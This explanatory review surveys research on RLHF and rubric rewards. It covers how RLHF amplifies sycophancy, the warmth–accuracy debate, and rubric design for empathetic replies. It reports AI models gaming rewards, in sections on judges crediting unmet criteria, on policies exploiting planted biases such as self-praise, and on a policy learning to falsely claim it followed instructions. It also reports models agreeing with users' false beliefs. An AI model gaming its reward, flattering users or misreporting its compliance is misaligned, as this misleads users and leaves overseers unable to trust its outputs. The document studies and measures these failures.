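Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this should happen. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. In the idealised version of RLHF that they study, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward *r*:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*βr*)

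Here *β* is the strength of the optimisation. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies receive larger factors on average than correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, the condition is that agreeing replies have the higher average reward.

If 62% of raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the agreeing reply about 0.5 higher. If this gap holds for every such pair and the policy starts by agreeing in 30% of its replies, optimisation multiplies its 3:7 odds of agreeing by exp(0.5*β*).

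| Strength of optimisation, *β* | Replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 96% |

The policy now almost always does what only a modest majority of raters preferred. The result also depends on how often the policy agreed before optimisation. A policy that started by agreeing in one reply in a thousand would agree in only 5% of replies at the strongest setting, so a model that already gives the right answer very consistently is fairly safe.

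Real rewards are less uniform than this. Raters may slightly prefer agreement in most pairs but strongly prefer correction in a few, and those few can give correction the higher average reward. Strong optimisation also favours the highest-scoring replies, so a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can make agreement more common even when correction has the higher average.

A test of the prediction used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-*n* selection then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as predicted. Because corrections scored higher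 on most questions, a developer who looked only at the overall average could miss the failures.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, since someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer a reply that shares it. If they are right, the thumbs ratings in ChatGPT would be more prone to the bias, because they come from the users who wrote the prompts. This would also be a problem for training empathy, because the person who wrote the message is otherwise the best judge of whether a reply comforted them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect training to amplify a bias from raters' fatigue or stress in the same way, if such a bias exists.

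The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at its original rate. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 would return the policy's rate of agreement to 30%. The researchers prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they have not tried it in training. The method also requires a program that recognises agreement, and a policy could learn to agree in ways the program misses. It is harder still to apply to emotional conversations. If the man who lost his job says that his manager acted out of spite, nobody in the pipeline knows whether the belief is false.

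### Does warmth cost accuracy?

Warmth and agreement often occur together in people's writing, so training a model to be warm might make it less truthful even if no rater rewarded a falsehood. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o. They took real conversations with chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the content, and trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies. The models then answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

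The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also said they were sad, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the averages for the four sets of questions (4.9 to 8.6). On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, all but the smallest model did about as well as before, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

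Further training can damage a model, whatever the style of the examples. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and concise. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the damage.

In October 2026, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* disputed this conclusion. The researchers rebuilt the set of conversations on a larger scale and added a version with the original replies, neither warm nor cold. They trained three models of about eight billion parameters on each version. On the three sets of questions used in both studies (general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine), accuracy fell by an average of about six points with both the original and the warm replies. The paper attributes the decline to the mismatch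 between long chats and short factual questions.

The two controls support opposite conclusions, perhaps because the studies differed. The cold control used much larger models, which further training may damage less. The original replies came from users' conversations with ChatGPT, and training newer models to imitate them may have done harm that training on rewritten replies, cold or warm, would not. Training the same models on the original, cold and warm versions of the same conversations would settle most of the disagreement, but nobody has done this yet.

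The reply's own results suggest that warmth training still does some harm. Most of the damage disappeared when the training examples resembled the test questions, but the warm models still scored 23, 9 and 13 points lower than the original models on a test of whether a model stands by its beliefs under pressure. Training that used warmth only for emotional messages caused smaller drops in two of the models and an improvement in the third. The paper's sycophancy test is inconclusive because the original models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time, which left little room for them to get worse.

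Both studies mainly trained models to imitate warm replies. The closest case to RLHF is a small experiment in the October paper, which trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a reward for empathy and additional terms for length and general quality. The model became more empathetic, but it recalled fewer facts and was less honest about its beliefs. This single run on one model is weak evidence of a general trade-off, but it fits the pattern in the counselling and sycophancy work, where training reduced qualities that the reward left out. The paper suggests rewarding empathy and correctness together, which would be fairly easy for factual questions because a program can check the answers.

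## Rubrics as rewards

A rubric lets developers reward several qualities together, such as empathy and correctness, by giving each its own criteria. It also gives the judge narrower questions that are easier to answer, such as "does the reply offer a practical step?" instead of "is the reply empathetic?" Whether the reward improves depends on how accurately the judge applies the criteria and on what the criteria leave out.

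### Full marks for a form letter

*Kardia-R1* (2025) describes a rubric reward for emotional support. A model judge scores each reply on five criteria, including empathy and relevance to the user's needs, and a formula rescales the total to between 0 and 1. This score makes up a third of the reward. The rest depends on the reply's structure and on a rule that checks whether the model has labelled the user's emotion correctly.

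The invented rubric for the man who lost his job is simpler, with four yes-or-no criteria. Suppose the policy writes a third reply, C: "Losing a job is upsetting. Telling your wife may be hard. Check your severance terms. There is no right way to feel."

| Criterion (weight) | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to his feelings before giving advice (1.0) | Met | Not met | Met |
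| Addresses his worry about telling his wife (0.7) | Met | Met | Met |
| Offers a practical step (0.3) | Not met | Met | Met |
| Avoids telling him how he ought to feel (0.9) | Met | Met | Met |
| Reward | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Reply C scores highest, though it reads like a form letter with one sentence for each criterion. If these three replies formed a group in DeepSeek's procedure, C's advantage would be about 1.0 and A's about 0.3, so training would push the policy about three times as strongly towards C as towards A, the warmer reply.

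C meets all four criteria, so the judge scored it correctly, but the rubric has no criterion for sounding as if someone had read his message. Judges can also make errors of their own. If a reply said only that "redundancy affects whole families", a careless judge might credit it with addressing his worry about his wife. A better judge would avoid that error but would still give C full marks.

### Credit for something the reply left out

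In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the judge's errors separately from criteria missing from the rubric. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the rewards in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied them in others. A panel of three leading models, which never supplied rewards, graded the same replies against the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's score and the reward came from the training judge.

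Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger judge agreed with it on 92% of both. During training with the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge was rejected by all three panel members.

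| Training judge | Medicine: new credits the panel rejected | Science: new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

The share of wrong credits could have risen because real progress slowed, even if the policy got no better at fooling the judge. If 40 wrong credits arrive alongside 60 deserved ones, 40% are wrong. If deserved credits then fall to 20, the same 40 wrong ones make up 67%. Either way, the policy was learning mostly from the judge's mistakes by the end. Its score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

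Mahmoud and colleagues sorted by cause 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly credited a reply with meeting a criterion. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the reply had only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted something only loosely related. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. With a criterion such as "names his fear and asks about it", a judge may credit a reply that does only one of the two, so developers would do better to split it into separate criteria.

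In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested judges more directly by deleting the content that a criterion required. They took 1,000 replies that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed generic statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some of the original credits were probably undeserved, in which case there was nothing relevant to delete, but removing the required content should still have lowered the rates far more than it did.

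Their remedy is to ask the judge, for each criterion, whether the reply satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and then to use the lowest of the three scores. The full method raised scores on the hardest part of HealthBench by 2.5 to 3.2 points, but it also rewrites criteria, changes their weights and adds a quiz on the reply's content, so the gain can't be credited to the three questions alone.

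### When a better judge isn't enough

To look for criteria missing from the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare replies from before and after training. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

The trained model's answers were more complete, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but they lost 2.9 points for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on checking that a claim was true or that something was absent. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list every way it could be bloated or misleading.

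The stronger judge helped here too. Overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. These are single training runs, and models made the overall comparisons. But model judges often favour longer replies, so their preference for the shorter answers from before training is fairly convincing.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. When the reward adds up separate criteria, a policy can fail the one that matters and make up the points on easy ones. Reply B, for example, ignores the man's feelings and still scores 0.66.

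The researchers trained a model on medical rubrics and gave it two scores. The coverage score was based on detailed criteria like those used in training. The appropriateness score was based on separate criteria, written by physicians, about whether the answer made the right decision for the user. The researchers then changed the reward but kept the same criteria.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
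|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria grouped, with credit only if the whole group is met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. The researchers' method rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit. It scored 36.8, well below the untrained model.

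If the rubric for the man who lost his job gave credit for the criteria on his feelings and his worry about his wife only when a reply met both, reply B's reward would fall from 0.66 to 0.41. Reply C would still get full marks, because changing how the criteria are combined cannot add one that the rubric lacks.

These medical results may not apply to jokes or stories. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. Two judges that weren't given a rubric also preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers don't know why, but they raise the possibility that a model trained on writing works extra material into the text, whereas one trained on medicine tends to tack it on.

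### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody knows the true quality of a reply, so it is hard to tell when reward hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a bias of their own:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the reply has the planted feature

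Researchers planted a bias toward one feature at a time: particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the reply itself. A four-billion-parameter policy then trained on either health questions or general instructions, for eight runs in total. In six of them, the policy learned to exploit the bias.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
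|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that good replies contained the feature more often than poor ones. On each task, the policy exploited features sooner when they were more closely associated with good replies. One explanation is that ordinary training makes good replies more common, along with any feature associated with them, so the policy earns the bonus more often. With only three biases per task, the order on both tasks would match this explanation by chance about one time in 36, so the pattern needs more tests.

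If the explanation is right, it is a problem for training empathy with a judge's scores. Comforting replies often contain an apology, so a policy would probably start exploiting a judge's bias towards apologies early in training.

Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the share of replies with the planted feature rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because the model had trouble producing it. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the fixed format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

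The planted bias toward self-praise did the most damage. The policy trained on health questions with that bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training. Training with the ordinary judge alone raised the score to 47.4. Something similar can happen without a planted bias. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) found that a policy trained with an existing rubric-based reward model learned to claim that it had followed the instructions. It then did worse than the untrained model on a test of instruction following.

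Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs to find when hacking starts, without knowing which bias they planted. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined one step at a time each missed three runs. Every run contained hacking, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

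### Programs and blindfolds

Giving the judge less to decide can reduce its errors. Yu, Wang and colleagues did this for questions about images in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026). When a criterion has a definite answer, a language model only copies the relevant value from the reply, and a program compares it with the correct one. The model is not shown the image or the correct answer, since it might otherwise work out or copy an answer that the reply never gave.

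The researchers tested each safeguard on ordinary replies and on 1,000 deliberately faulty ones, including replies with no final answer and replies written to fool the judge.

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary replies | Wrong credit, no final answer | Wrong credit, written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| No program to check values | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
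| Judge sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Nothing hidden from the judge | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |

The safeguards made almost no difference on ordinary replies, so a developer who tested them only on those replies would see no reason to use them. They helped modestly on faulty replies, but with every safeguard in place the judge still marked nearly a fifth of the criteria as met in replies written to fool it.

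Liu and Wang let their judge write and run short programs to check anything countable, such as word limits or forbidden terms. A program could also count the apologies or questions in a supportive reply, but not assess whether asking a question was kind. Hiding information can also make a judge less reliable when quality depends on context. In *Echo-N1*, the judge that saw only a single line of dialogue rewarded natural-sounding lines that made no sense in the conversation.

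### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each training step and scores all the replies to a prompt on the rest. Reply C beats reply A only because it offers a practical step. With half the criteria removed, reply C would lose that lead on about half of the training steps, while a reply that was better on several criteria would usually stay ahead.

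The researchers trained models on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models on other questions from the same fields. For the largest model, removing about half the criteria from the rubrics raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Removing 30–50% worked best overall, and removing 60% was slightly worse than removing none.

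Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which make random removal less effective. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria as a block raises this to one time in two, and doing so further improved results for every model size in both fields.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have given a score of 67.5, well above the late-training average of 57.4 with dropout. But finding the peak requires a trustworthy score during training, and the stronger judge cost about twenty times as much as the training judge.

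Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper signal. The policy writes replies while seeing the rubric, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write them without it. That gap shrinks as the policy learns the criteria. The signal closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The signal can't be used to detect a criterion missing from the rubric, because it and the panel's score both depend on that rubric.

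Dropout has the same limitation, since removing criteria at random never adds one that penalises responses for sounding like a form letter. A person or a model has to identify the fault and add a criterion for it, as the language model did in Baldo and colleagues' evolving penalties. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before training starts, which would take less effort if developers could foresee what a policy will learn to do.

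### Criteria learned from people's choices

Developers can also infer the criteria and their weights from people's preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model read batches of ten comparisons along with people's choices and proposed criteria that might explain them. The researchers merged duplicates, which left about a dozen criteria, such as whether the stored facts were relevant and whether a reply assumed too much about the user. They then fitted each criterion's weight to people's choices.

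| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the reply that ignored stored facts | 55.0% |
| Model judge without the criteria | 58.1% |
| Model judge given the criteria | 59.6% |
| Criteria with learned weights | 72.8% |

The paper's introduction gives 59.6% as the unaided judge's accuracy, but its results show that this judge already had the criteria. Writing the criteria down added only 1.5 points, while learning how much weight to give each one added another 13. These figures cover only clear preferences, so accuracy would probably be lower on everyday choices.

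The two largest weights were for more headings and greater length. People may want both when they ask ChatGPT for information, but they would be poor things to reward in a message meant to comfort someone. A policy could raise its score by adding headings to its message to the man who lost his job. The researchers have not yet used the model for training.

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on learned rubrics. Their rubric has three parts: understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. A separate model writes new criteria and weights at each turn, so comfort can count for more early in a conversation and practical help later. The rubric-writing model learned partly from 2,800 pairs of replies, each judged by three people, and earned a higher reward when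 its rubric favoured the reply that most of them preferred.

On the EMPA benchmark, the trained policy scored 83.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, compared with 28.1 for the best earlier method. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the scores were 38.4 and 25.4, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. The three parts of the rubric come from the paper that introduced EMPA, so the reward and the test share a definition of empathy. On EQBench3, a more independent test, the same policy gained only 2.6 to 7.7 points. That is probably a better guide to how much the method helps, although these scores also come from model judges.

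*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) similarly rewards a model for writing rubrics that rank the report people preferred above the one they rejected. This approach can miss criteria that matter. If both replies in every pair already avoid telling the man how to feel, a criterion against doing so doesn't help predict which reply people preferred, and the rubric-writing model isn't rewarded for including it. A policy trained on the resulting rubric could then start telling him how to feel without losing any reward. Liu and Wang found evidence of this kind of problem. When they trained their rubric writer to predict preferences, its predictions improved but its rubrics agreed less with those written by experts.

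### Easy to agree on

Raters judge more consistently when criteria describe visible acts. Experts in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed well on whether a reply gave advice, while psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study barely agreed on a broad empathy scale, even with a rubric. A developer may therefore be tempted to keep only the criteria that raters agree on.

The size of this loss depends on how closely the visible acts track kindness. Suppose that, without random error, a checklist of visible acts would correlate with kindness at 0.5 and people's overall impressions would correlate with it at 0.9. Suppose also that a single checklist score has a reliability of 0.8 and a single impression 0.2. These numbers are invented, but the reliabilities are within the range that studies have reported. If quality and scores follow normal distributions, choosing the highest-scoring of sixteen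 replies improves kindness on average by 1.77 standard deviations times the correlation between the score and kindness.

| Score used to choose | Gain with one judgement | Gain with sixteen judgements averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of visible acts | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Overall impression | 0.71 | 1.42 |

With one judgement per reply, the checklist is slightly better, because a single impression is so noisy. With sixteen, the impression is far better, because most of its error is random and averages out, while most of the checklist's is systematic and does not. The table also overstates how well the checklist would work as a reward, because training can weaken its link with kindness. Before training, a writer who mentions the man's wife has probably thought about his situation. Once a policy is rewarded for mentioning her, the mention is much weaker evidence of such thought.

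Humour has the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. The office-chat experiment gave credit for staying on topic and avoiding repetition, but Larson acknowledges that neither shows a reply is funny. Vural and colleagues rewarded explanations of cartoons for mentioning the important visual details and for their style, but only when the model had also chosen the right caption. This is a sensible safeguard, because details and style can't earn a reward by themselves.

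Liu and Wang combine the two kinds of judgement differently. They first score a reply by how many firm requirements it meets, and use graded qualities only to rank replies that meet the same number. For the man who lost his job, the requirements could rule out replies that dismiss his feelings or lecture him, and an average of several people's impressions could rank the others. Reply C would meet the requirements but would probably rank below reply A.
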